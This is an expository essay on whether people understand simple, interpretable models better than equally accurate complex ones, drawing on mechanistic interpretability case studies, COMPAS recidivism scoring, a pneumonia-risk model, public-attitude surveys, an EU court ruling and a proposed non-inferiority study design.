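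Bell and colleagues' surveys compared the two options most directly, but they were too coarse to show which people understand better. When the two are equally accurate, the burden of proof should fall on those who want to keep the forest, because post-hoc explanations have rarely improved people's predictions and the rule list needs none. If the bank has only the forest, it could train a short rule list to copy the forest's outputs and then test both against actual repayments. If the list were as accurate on the measures the bank cares about, the bank could use it to make the decisions, and its rules would correctly explain those decisions even where the forest disagreed.

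## Neural networks of equal performance examined from the inside

Methods such as LIME explain a model by measuring how its outputs change with its inputs. Specialists in mechanistic interpretability instead examine a neural network's weights, the numbers that set how strongly one unit affects another, to try to work out what the network computes. They usually look for circuits, which are small parts of a network that each carry out one task. A circuit is sufficient for its task if the network can still do the task when researchers disable everything else, and necessary if disabling only the circuit ruins the network's performance on the task.

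Participants in most of the experiments so far had minutes or hours with a model and saw only what the researchers showed them, whereas specialists have full access to a network and may spend days on it. Specialists' case studies therefore give some idea of how much anyone can currently understand about a network and whether networks that perform equally well are equally easy to analyze.

### Two ways to add on a clock

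*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) examines a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. The network was trained to add numbers as on a clock face, where 8 + 6 = 2, but with 113 numbers instead of 12. It was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got all of those right but kept failing on the others until, after about 10,000 rounds of training, it got almost all of them right too.

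The network has more than 200,000 weights, so it is a complex model in the sense used here. Yet the researchers found a compact procedure inside it. The network places the numbers around a circle and adds them by rotation. It stores each number a as the cosine and sine of an angle, wa, and combines two numbers with a rule from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

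It then scores every possible answer c:

score = cos(w(a + b − c))

On a 12-number clock, w is 30 degrees. For 8 + 6, the answer 2 scores cos(360°), or 1, and the neighbouring answer 3 scores cos(330°), or 0.87. The real network calculates scores for five different values of w and adds them up, which makes the right answer stand out more.

These five cosines account for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. When the researchers removed the five frequencies, the network did no better than guessing. Removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved its performance. This is much stronger evidence than a good match between outputs, because the researchers changed the network itself and its performance changed as their account predicted.

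Other networks solve the same problem differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied two small transformers that added numbers modulo 59 with 100% accuracy. One used the procedure above, which they call the Clock. In the other, the researchers held constant the attention mechanism, which transformers can use to multiply inputs, and the network used a procedure they call the Pizza.

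The Pizza finds the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. On a 12-number clock, the midpoints of all pairs that add up to 4 lie on the line from 2 to 8. Each answer has its own line, so the network can find the answer from the line that the midpoint is on. Its score for an answer is approximately:

score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The first factor depends on how far apart the numbers are. It makes no difference to which answer is right, but it can shrink the score until the right answer no longer stands out:

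| Sum | Steps apart | Clock's score for 4 | Pizza's score for 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 + 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 0 + 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 11 + 5 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

The numbers 11 and 5 are opposite each other on the clock, so their midpoint is its centre, which lies on every line. The pairs 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 have the same midpoint, although their answers differ. The trained network avoids this problem by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that numbers far apart on one circle may be close together on another. With one circle it got 32.8% of sums right, with three 91.4%, and with all six 100%.

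Both networks get every sum right, but an accurate explanation of one would be wrong for the other. This error could be easy to miss. When the researchers isolated single circles in the Pizza network, the Clock formula still accounted for about 75% of the variation in the network's scores, compared with more than 99% for the Pizza formula.

Many networks used neither procedure. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained arranged the numbers in circles, and the share fell to between 6% and 12% for those with two to four layers. The others used lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left for later work. These shares depend on the study's design, because the researchers varied how much attention each network could use. Still, perfect accuracy does not guarantee that a network uses a procedure anyone has worked out.

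Whether two procedures count as different also depends on how closely we look. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) treats the Clock and the Pizza as versions of one strategy, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. In the exact version, a number below 12 that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3 and remainder 2 when divided by 4 must be 10. In the networks, each group of units narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced numbers, and together the groups identify a single number. Both descriptions can be right, but predicting which sums would fail if a circle were missing requires the more detailed one.

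### Networks with fewer connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to design networks that were easy to understand, which had not been a goal for the Clock and Pizza networks. They trained transformers to predict the next token (a word or symbol) in Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each part of the network to zero. They kept nearly all the weights at first and reduced the share over the first half of training, leaving about one in 1,000 in the sparsest networks. Each unit then has few connections, which makes the network less likely to spread one concept across many units.

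To compare these networks with ordinary "dense" ones, the researchers used loss, a penalty for giving a low probability to the correct next token:

loss = average of −ln(probability given to the correct token)

Researchers took a sparse and a dense network with about the same loss on Python code in general, and tested both on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers. One task was to close a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. For each task, a program searched for the smallest circuit that kept the loss at or below a target, usually 0.15, which corresponds to giving the correct answer a probability of about 86%. The program disabled all units outside the circuit by fixing them at their average values. At any given target, the sparse network's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as the dense network's.

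Among neural networks, this is the closest case to two models that perform equally well but are not equally easy to understand. Their accuracy may still differ, because networks with the same average loss can choose the right token on different shares of cases. The factor of 16 is a difference in circuit size, which Gao and colleagues acknowledge is only a proxy for interpretability. They therefore spent about a day on each of three circuits, chosen because they looked simple.

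The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes, such as units and channels, and 9 connections. One unit responds to any quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention step uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or, if it is nested inside another list, two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. In a simplified version, two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, and one gives 0.1. But two among 50 give only 0.04, so a long nested list can have a lower average than a short flat one. The researchers predicted that the whole network would close long nested lists with only one bracket, and it did. They also got it to close a flat list with two by putting an unmatched bracket in a comment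 before it.

The researchers predicted errors that a person who knew only the task would not expect, which is a demanding kind of counterfactual simulation. Dense networks of similar capability also failed on long lists, so in this case studying the more understandable network revealed something about the less understandable ones. The researchers still had to test the dense networks to find this out, and the evidence is limited to one mistake on one task.

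Gao and colleagues have also begun to connect the two kinds of network by training a sparse one and a dense one together, along with "bridges" that translate between their internal signals. When they changed the sparse network's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change to the dense network, the dense network became much more likely to produce the other type.

The sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and to use as dense networks of similar capability. In a network of a given size, removing more weights makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Larger networks improve both, but the researchers struggled to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect the method to match the most capable models. Even in the small networks, large parts of the computation remain uninterpreted, according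 to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025).

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, give an idea of how large those parts may be. Their program set one weight at a time to zero and recorded where in a text the network's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when the weight mattered. The rule counted only if, on new text, restoring the weight where the rule applied repaired at least 75% of the damage and restoring it everywhere else repaired no more than 25%. By their strictest test, 15.0% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights they sampled in two sparse networks had such a rule, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense ones. Sparsity evidently helps, but most nonzero weights in the sparse networks still have no such rule. The rules describe only when a weight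 matters, and the study did not ask people to use them.

### Several explanations of one network

A small circuit that performs a task may not be the one the network uses. Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained sparse networks on simple stories and again found that they usually had smaller circuits than a dense network. But one test shows how the search for a circuit can go wrong. The network had to complete sentences like "When Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him" or "her", whichever referred to the first person named.

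Every sentence used in the search named one man and one woman, so a circuit could give the same answers by matching the sex of the first person or by choosing the opposite of the second person's sex. These two rules give different answers only when both people are of the same sex. The full network was right on 81% of those sentences, so it was presumably using the first rule.

Drori ran the search 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs produced a circuit that performed well enough. Many of these circuits followed the second rule and were almost always wrong about two people of the same sex. So the same method, applied to the same network, produced explanations that make opposite predictions. The search even found a circuit of about 30 nodes for the nonsense task of completing sentences about men with "is" and sentences about women with "when".

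This is a strong objection to accepting a circuit just because it is small and gives the right outputs, but a weaker one to sparse training itself, as Drori concedes. Drori disabled units by setting them to zero, and suspects that fixing them at their averages, as Gao and colleagues did, may give more faithful circuits, though larger ones. The problem also occurs outside sparse networks. According to *Certified Circuits* (2026), replacing the examples that define a task with equivalent ones can substantially change the circuit found. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) raises a similar concern about methods that replace parts of a network with sparser approximations, which may reach the same outputs in a different way.

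More examples would have shown that the rule about Leo and Mia was wrong, but sometimes testing outputs cannot distinguish between two explanations. For example, a network might flag a loan application when exactly one of two warning signs is present. One part of it checks for "at least one sign, but not both". A second part checks for "the first sign without the second, or the second without the first". Either part alone produces the right output in all four possible cases. Two researchers could each find a different part, disable the other, and publish different accounts of how the network decides.

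The loan officer could use either account to predict the network's outputs. The difference matters to an engineer who wants to stop the network from using the second sign, because changing one part would leave the other in place. An explanation therefore needs to be unique only for some purposes, and several incompatible explanations may work equally well for people who only need to predict what a network will do.

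### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to grade explanations of a network's workings without asking people to judge them. Researchers who understand how a network works should be able to prove that it is accurate without checking every input, and the better they understand it, the shorter the proof can be.

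Researchers trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible inputs. They give more attention to larger numbers and copy the number that gets the most. Each increase of 1 multiplies the attention by about 3.4, so 40 gets roughly 12 times as much as 38.

The longest proof runs the network on every input. A shorter one uses the fact that the attention step takes a weighted average. To show that the network is right about 5, 9, 40 and 12, for example, it is enough to check related inputs that contain 40, 12 and at most one other number from the list. Even shorter proofs use more of the explanation of how attention works. A proof must allow for the worst possible behavior from any part of the network it leaves unexplained.

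| Proof | Computer operations | Accuracy guaranteed | Values left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 141 trillion | 99.9% | 1 billion |
| Use the network's overall structure | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Also use how attention works | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |

The last column gives the number of values still to be looked up to describe the network's behaviour fully. The shorter proofs leave fewer of them, which supports the link between length and understanding, but they also guarantee less. Without a trick that relies on knowing which parts of the network barely vary, the third proof guarantees only 34.9%, at about the same length.

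Nearly all the networks were almost perfectly accurate and they all used the same basic procedure, but the explanation fitted some better than others. In some, a single pattern described the attention step almost completely. In others, the pattern left more out, and proofs of the same kind tended to guarantee less.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents this method as a way to assess both the accuracy and the simplicity of an explanation. It is a good check on specialists, who cannot get a strong guarantee from a vague story. It has two weaknesses as a measure of human understanding. First, people may understand a model well even when the guarantee is weak. Small unexplained errors could in theory add up to a large one, and Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short reason why they don't. Second, a computer has to carry out the two million operations. A person who read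 only the sentence "It attends to the largest number and copies it" would correctly predict about 99.9% of the outputs, although the sentence alone proves nothing.

The bank could try to use such a proof to show that its forest agrees with the rule list on at least a certain share of all possible applicants. This would guarantee a level of fidelity that the bank could otherwise only estimate from a sample. The proof might be very long, because many questions about forests are hard even for a computer to answer. The bank could not prove in this way that its forest is accurate, because there is no formula for who will repay.

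### Whether outsiders could use the explanations

All of these explanations come from the researchers themselves, and their success at predicting a network's behaviour is poor evidence that anyone else could do it. Researchers could test this by having outsiders read an explanation and then predict the network's behaviour on new cases. No such test appears to have been published for the networks described here.

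For the addition networks, ordinary forward simulation would be useless, since anyone who can add would score 100% without knowing how the network works. Questions about damaged networks would be more informative. A reader who understood the Pizza procedure should be able to say that a network with only one circle left would fail on numbers almost opposite each other on it. With the Clock, the distance between the numbers should not matter. Zhong and colleagues confirmed both patterns, so the correct answers are already known. For the bracket circuit, outsiders could be asked to predict which lists the network would close wrongly.

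Recent evaluations have mostly tested AI systems instead of people. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) tests whether an AI system can reproduce the explanations in six published circuit studies, and gives the slowness of human evaluation as a reason for automating it. In *The Story is Not the Science* (2026), AI agents try to replicate ten known findings, one of which involves the same kind of trigonometry as the Clock. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) finds that agents can produce useful explanations of circuits, but warns that they may remember published answers instead of working them out. These tests don't measure whether people can use the explanations that AI systems find.

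Ordinary users would also struggle with the explanations as they stand. A loan officer would need to learn some trigonometry and how attention works before she could understand the account of the addition network. Someone could rewrite it in plain language, but that version would need its own test, since people often read too much into simple explanations.

The tasks are also unusually easy to explain. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) notes that most detailed circuit studies involve small models, narrow tasks or artificial benchmarks. Researchers already knew how to add hours on a clock or close a bracket, so they could recognise a sensible procedure in the network. Nobody has such a procedure for predicting who will repay a loan, and a network trained on loans may rely on hundreds of weak patterns that can't be described briefly.

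Small size alone does not make a network easy to understand either. *AlgZoo*, which the Alignment Research Center released in January 2026 as a challenge to the field, is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The largest one that the center's researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. Their standard for understanding is much stricter than a loan officer needs, and people may predict a network's behavior well long before they meet that standard.

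## Evidence from systems in use and from surveys

Simple models have also matched the accuracy of complex or secret ones in courts, hospitals and a power network. These cases show what people noticed or did once they could read a model, including things no experimenter had planned. They are not a representative sample, because researchers tend to write up cases where reading the model revealed something striking, so they can show that a benefit or harm is possible but not how common it is. Hardly anyone tested whether the people involved understood the models.

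### COMPAS and a model with two inputs

COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of rearrest, had been used to assess more than a million people by 2018, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018). Dressel and Farid compared it with a linear model that used only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018). The linear model was 67% accurate and COMPAS was 65% accurate, according to Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018).

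COMPAS's owner, equivant, objected in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that the researchers had probably built and tested their model on the same data, which can exaggerate accuracy. But a model with only two weights and a constant can overfit several thousand records only slightly. The company had a stronger argument for testing the model on outside data, since a geographic analysis in *Interpretable, Fair & Accurate Machine Learning for Crim. Recid. Prediction* (2020) suggests that developers should train separate models for separate places. The company also welcomed the tie between the simple model and COMPAS as further evidence that COMPAS predicts well.

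Neither side's argument helps a judge understand COMPAS, because with these error rates the two models could give different predictions for as many as 68% of defendants.

The three-rule list mentioned earlier matches COMPAS more closely. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Rudin reports that its rates of false alarms and missed arrests in Broward County, Florida, are similar to those of COMPAS, though the two models may be wrong about different people.

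Dressel and Farid also asked 400 online workers to predict rearrest from 50 short descriptions each. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* reports that the workers were right 62% of the time on average. In *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues reply that the workers had an unfair advantage because they saw only seven relevant facts, learned the right answer after every case, and could earn a $5 bonus for beating 65%. This dispute matters to a court deciding whether it needs a score, but it has no bearing on whether people understand COMPAS, because the workers predicted arrests rather than COMPAS's outputs.

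### A secret model that may be simple

Critics often describe COMPAS as a model with 137 inputs. equivant says that it has six and that most of the 137 questionnaire items concern a person's needs, not the risk of reoffending. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, quote the formula for violent reoffending from the company's guide for practitioners. With the unpublished weights written as w₁ to w₅, it is:

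score = −w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × vocation and education + w₅ × history of noncompliance

The last three terms are subtotals that together draw on 26 questionnaire items, so the number of inputs to the score depends partly on whether one counts answers or subtotals. If the weights and the rules for the subtotals were public, a person could probably work out a score by hand in a few minutes. This supports Rudin's view that COMPAS is a black box only because of secrecy.

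Secrecy alone can mislead experts. If the published formula for the risk score were exact, the lowest scores at each age would form a straight line, but in the Florida data they form a bent one. *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) reports that the company replied that the formula was only an informal description. Practitioners who took the formula in their guide literally would have been wrong about how the score uses age.

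The news organisation ProPublica had fitted a linear surrogate to COMPAS and concluded from it that the score was biased against black defendants. Rudin, Wang and Coker removed their estimate of the effect of age and tried to predict the rest of the score from criminal history, with and without race. A random forest's typical error was 0.524 with race and 0.533 without it. So two surrogates can match the score almost equally well even though only one uses race, and outsiders can't tell whether the score itself depends on race without the real formula.

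The company that makes COMPAS says that every agency using it can see its variables, logic and scoring process. The legal scholar Brandon Garrett, whom Rudin and colleagues quote, says that the judge understands the calculation no better than the defence does. Both could be right if the agencies don't pass this information on. In Wisconsin, presentence reports must include a warning that the company has kept the weights secret.

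Officials may also call a model complex when it is not. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) describes how officials blamed a "very complex algorithm" for putting administrators ahead of frontline health workers for Covid vaccines. The algorithm was a fairly simple formula written by hand. People may need no explanation of such a model beyond the published formula.

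### Mistakes in a long questionnaire

Staff are more likely to make a data-entry mistake on a longer form. If they enter 1% of answers wrongly and errors are independent, about 75% of COMPAS questionnaires, which have 137 items, would contain at least one mistake and about 40% would contain two or more. That is fewer than Rudin and colleagues suggest when they say this error rate could put several wrong entries on almost every questionnaire. Only mistakes in 26 of the items can change the score for violence, and about 23% of forms would have at least one of those. If a model used only two inputs, 2% of forms would have a mistake that could change its score.

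Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner, was denied parole after a miscalculated COMPAS score. He noticed the mistake on his form only after the decision, which Rudin and colleagues blame on the form's complexity. Even then, he could not show that the wrong answer had affected his score, because the formula was secret. A shorter form might have helped him notice the mistake sooner, but he would still have needed a published formula to show its effect on his score.

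Rudin and colleagues also found people with long criminal records who had very low COMPAS scores. One man's history included cocaine trafficking and aggravated battery of a pregnant woman, yet he received a 1, the lowest possible risk. The researchers suspect a data error but cannot confirm it. Another man, charged with kidnapping, received a 1 because he had no prior crimes and COMPAS ignores the current charge. Rudin thinks many judges may not know that COMPAS ignores it, which a short quiz could test.

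A simple public formula does not prevent such mistakes. In California, someone using a very simple scoring system entered a much shorter criminal history than the defendant actually had. The defendant was released before trial and murdered a bystander. Anyone with the correct record could have found the error by recalculating the score, but someone still had to do so.

### Doctors and engineers reading a model

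*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a research project from the mid-1990s that trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, but a less accurate set of rules included a surprising one, that patients with asthma had a lower risk of death.

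The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the prediction to send them home would have put them in danger. The team assumed that the networks had learned the same pattern and decided not to use them on patients.

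The team could have fixed the asthma problem in a network, such as by removing asthma from its inputs, but they worried more about similar patterns that nobody had found. So they chose logistic regression. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could correct it by changing one weight. On one data set this meant accepting an AUC of 0.77 instead of 0.86.

Comparing the models' accuracy would not have exposed the danger. The test patients with asthma had received the same intensive care as those in the training data, so rating them low-risk improved a model's accuracy. Two models can therefore be equally accurate because both have learned the same misleading pattern. Here, people inferred that the complex networks had learned the pattern because a simple model trained on the same data had, but they never tested the networks for it.

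Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues reused one of the data sets, with 14,199 patients, and studied a newer one on patients who return to hospital within 30 days. They used GAMs and an extended version that also includes charts for some pairs of inputs.

| Model | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
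| LogitBoost (a boosting method) | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| GAM | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| GAM with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |

The old neural network had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the pneumonia data shown here, which puts it roughly level with the best GAM. The GAM's curves showed the asthma pattern again, along with lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect that these patients also got earlier or more aggressive care. A readable model shows only the patterns it has learned, so it can miss patterns in another model. In AAAS's 2017 talk *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the speaker says his team believes the 1990s network had learned the chest-pain pattern, but no one noticed because the rules had not included it.

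Interpreting a curve also took medical knowledge and caution. The predicted risk jumps at ages 67 and 86, and the researchers wondered whether retirement or different treatment of the very old might be responsible, but they could not rule out chance or the influence of other inputs. Laypeople often read too much into charts that are simpler than these.

The pneumonia model has 56 curves and charts, which someone with patience could work through by hand. The model for returning patients has more than 4,000, so it is complex in the sense used here, and it performs almost identically to LogitBoost. Caruana and colleagues show the six largest contributions for each of three patients and argue that people can fully understand the model's predictions. They did not ask doctors to predict the model's output for a new patient, or to say how the output would change if one fact about the patient were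 different.

People can sometimes catch a misleading pattern in a black box too. Rudin describes researchers who noticed that their neural network was responding to the word "portable" on X-ray images, which identified the type of machine rather than the patient's illness. This weakens the claim that only a readable model can reveal such problems, though they may still be easier to find in one.

In the New York manhole project, where engineers' comments on a linear model helped the team correct its data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Rudin says that interpreting the results and reprocessing the data brought significant improvements and exposed false assumptions about how the data were generated. The most accurate predictors were short models that the team built through this process. However, she gives no figure for the improvement and does not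 report showing the engineers a complex model with post-hoc explanations, which might have helped them find some of the same faults.

### What people say they want

Nussberger and colleagues surveyed 2,475 people without expertise in AI, in Britain and the United States. In nationally representative samples from the two countries, people rated the importance of being able to understand an AI's decisions at about 3.7 out of 5, even when the AI was accurate. In another study, 261 Americans rated the importance of explanation for systems that were 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% accurate. The average rating fell only slightly as accuracy rose, and never below 3.72. So people want explanations when they don't have to give up accuracy for them, as when a simple model is as accurate as a complex one.

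People answered differently when they had to choose between accuracy and explanation. On a slider that ran from "completely accurate" but unexplainable to completely explainable but "not at all accurate", they leaned modestly towards accuracy, by about a quarter of a standard deviation in the larger study. They leaned further when the stakes were high or resources were scarce, although they also valued explanation most in those conditions when it didn't reduce accuracy. These effects of stakes and scarcity on the trade-off were very small when each person saw only one version of a scenario. The researchers concede that defining accuracy in terms of fewer "mistakes" may have favoured it. The slider's ends were also unrealistic, since nobody would deploy a system that was not at all accurate.

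van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, gave people more time to think. In 2019, two English citizens' juries of 18 members each spent five days hearing experts and discussing three systems. The first was less accurate than a human expert but explained itself fully. The second, a random forest, matched the expert and gave a partial explanation, while the third, a deep neural network, beat the expert and gave none. The jurors voted for one system in each of four settings:

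| Setting | Full explanation, least accurate | Partial explanation | No explanation, most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

Jurors who favoured accuracy in medicine said it would save lives. One group compared getting a kidney to winning the lottery, where the winner does not need to know the order the balls came up in. In recruitment and criminal justice, jurors cared more about finding bias and about people learning how to improve their prospects. The criminal justice votes do not fit a general rule that people want accuracy more as the stakes rise.

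The juries had to assume a trade-off between accuracy and explanation, and the researchers chose accuracy levels to make the choices clear. That assumption is doubtful for recidivism, because *Interpretable, Fair & Accurate Machine Learning for Crim. Recid. Prediction* reports that several interpretable models predict as well as black boxes. Jurors who accepted less explanation to gain accuracy might have voted differently if they had known this.

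In medicine, professionals do not always share the jurors' priorities. The pneumonia team chose a less accurate model because they could understand it, and Nussberger and colleagues cite doctors who rejected AI systems because they could not see how the systems worked. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because the jurors took the stated accuracy as given, while the pneumonia team had reason to doubt that a model accurate on past patients would be safe for future ones.

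None of these surveys measured understanding. In their first study, Nussberger and colleagues told participants that people can know and understand how an explainable AI reaches a decision. Participants were therefore rating an explanation that was assumed to work, whereas many of the explanations in the experiments described earlier did not help people predict what a model would do.

### What European law counts as an explanation

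European data protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In case C-203/22, decided in 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union explained what this means. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer in Austria a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit check had rated the customer too great a risk.

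The Court held that the customer was entitled to a concise and intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, but telling the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result might be. If a company objects that the account would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

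Under this ruling, the bank could not just hand a refused applicant the 500 printed trees. The words "actually applied" also partly resolve Rudin's complaint that the law left unclear whether an explanation has to be faithful to the model. The Court suggests explaining how a different fact would change the result, but people often misjudge such changes even with a short set of rules in front of them. The Court did not require companies to test whether their customers understand the explanations.

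## A study that would answer the question

None of the experiments described so far compares a simple model to an equally accurate complex one using enough people and test cases to settle whether people understand both equally well. The methods for such a comparison exist, and the design proposed below combines them, with the bank's rule list and forest as the example.

### Choosing the models and the test cases

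The bank first has to decide what counts as a tie between the models. If it only accepts or refuses applicants, the models should match on accuracy and on each type of error. If it also sets interest rates, they should rank applicants by risk equally well. The bank should test this on many loans. If the models disagree on a tenth of 10,000 loans but get the same number right overall, their true accuracies probably differ by no more than about 0.6 percentage points.

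The researchers then measure how often the two models agree. If they agree on 90% of applicants, a participant who knows nothing about the forest can still predict its output correctly 90% of the time by applying the rule list. She will be wrong whenever the models disagree, but her overall score will still be high, so the researchers should score those cases separately.

If both models are right on 850 of 1,000 loans and agree on 900, then both are right on 800, both are wrong on 100, and each is right alone on 50. The table shows how often four imaginary participants would correctly predict the forest:

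| How the participant predicts the forest | Both right (800) | Both wrong (100) | Only forest right (50) | Only rule list right (50) | All 1,000 loans | Balanced test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the rule list | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 90% | 50% |
| Knows who will repay | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 85% | 50% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Knows the forest perfectly | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

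The balanced test has equal numbers of all four kinds of loan, such as ten of each, and half the borrowers of each kind defaulted. Knowing the rule list's output and the true outcome therefore doesn't help anyone predict the forest's output. (Hase and Bansal balanced their cases only by whether the model was right.) Anyone who reliably scores above 50% must know something about the forest itself. The same cases work for people predicting the rule list, because the test treats the two models alike.

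The balanced score doesn't show how well a person would do at work. For that, the researchers can weight her accuracy on each kind of loan by how common it is:

accuracy in use = 0.80 × both right + 0.10 × both wrong + 0.05 × only forest right + 0.05 × only rule list right

The participant who applies the rule list gets 90% on this measure. That may be good enough to plan the bank's workload, but it doesn't help an applicant who was refused under the forest and would have been approved under the rules.

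Disagreements also tend to be close calls, as they were in the Catalan prison data, so people may do badly on them only because the trees were almost evenly split. The researchers should record the trees' votes and compare cases with similar votes. Each participant should see a different random sample of loans, so that one easy case cannot change the result, as it could have in Bell and colleagues' surveys.

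### Five groups

The researchers assign participants at random to one of five groups:

| Group | Model to predict | Information beyond the model's outputs in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Rule list shown | Rule list | The three rules |
| Rule list hidden | Rule list | None |
| Forest unexplained | Forest | None |
| Forest with surrogate | Forest | The three rules, offered as a guide to the forest |
| Forest explained | Forest | Post-hoc explanations |

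The main comparison is between people who see the rule list and people who get explanations of the forest. Comparing the two groups that get no extra information shows whether the forest is harder to learn from use alone. Comparing people who get explanations of the forest with those who use it without them shows how much the explanations help.

People in the surrogate group see the same three rules but have to predict the forest's decisions. The researchers tell half of them that the rules are right as often as the forest, without saying how often the two agree. That half is in the same position as the loan officer who has just heard about the tie. If hearing this makes them rely on the rules more, they will do worse than the other half on cases where the rules and the forest disagree. The apartment experiments did not test this.

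During the test, people given the three rules can keep them in view, as a loan officer would. People given the forest with explanations can keep a general summary of it in view, but not an explanation of the test case, because that might reveal the output. A second round with the rules and summary hidden would show what each group remembers.

Most people will probably predict the three-rule list's decisions almost perfectly and the forest's less well. The result is harder to guess for a larger simple model, such as a points score based on eight facts, because seeing eight weights did not help people in the apartment experiments. The researchers should test both simple models, provided that the points score is also as accurate as the forest.

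### What participants do

Two tasks determine the study's result. In the first, forward simulation, participants predict the model's output for 40 new applicants. In the second, counterfactual simulation, they see other applicants with the model's outputs and predict what each output would be if one fact changed, such as the applicant's debts. The output should change in half of these cases, and the two models should respond differently to half of the changes.

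Two more tasks help to interpret the result. In the first, participants see the model's output and judge whether the borrower repaid. The researchers compare how often participants disagree with the model when it is wrong and when it is right. In the second, participants describe in writing how the model decides. There is no short, correct description of the forest to grade these against, so the researchers could turn each one into a rule and count how often its predictions match the forest's on new loans.

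Participants would rate their own understanding last, as a secondary measure. In the study by Baer and colleagues, five such ratings correlated strongly with one another (.65 to .83) but only weakly with prediction accuracy (.24 at most). More rating questions would probably just measure the same feeling more precisely.

### Why a non-significant difference is not enough

An ordinary significance test measures the evidence against the assumption that two groups are equal. If the result is not significant, the groups may be equal or the study may have been too small to detect a difference. Axelsson (2025), in *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions*, points out that such a result can be blamed on a lack of precision however large the study is. Researchers often overlook this problem. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of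 88 medical reports from the 1990s that investigated or claimed equivalence, 59 of which claimed it because a test showed no significant difference.

A non-inferiority test starts from the opposite assumption, that people understand the forest worse than the rule list by at least a fixed margin. The researchers reject this only if the data make it implausible. The number of people they need in each group is:

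n = 2 × SD² × (z₁ + z₂)² / margin²

- **SD** is the standard deviation, which measures how much people's scores vary. Baer and colleagues found .237 among people with fully correct explanations, the widest spread of their four groups.
- **z₁** is 1.645. It limits to 5% the chance of passing the test when the forest group is really worse by the full margin.
- **z₂** is 1.282. It gives a 90% chance of passing when the two groups are really equal.
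- **The margin** is .10, or four extra errors in 40 predictions.
- **The 2** is there because chance affects the averages of both groups.

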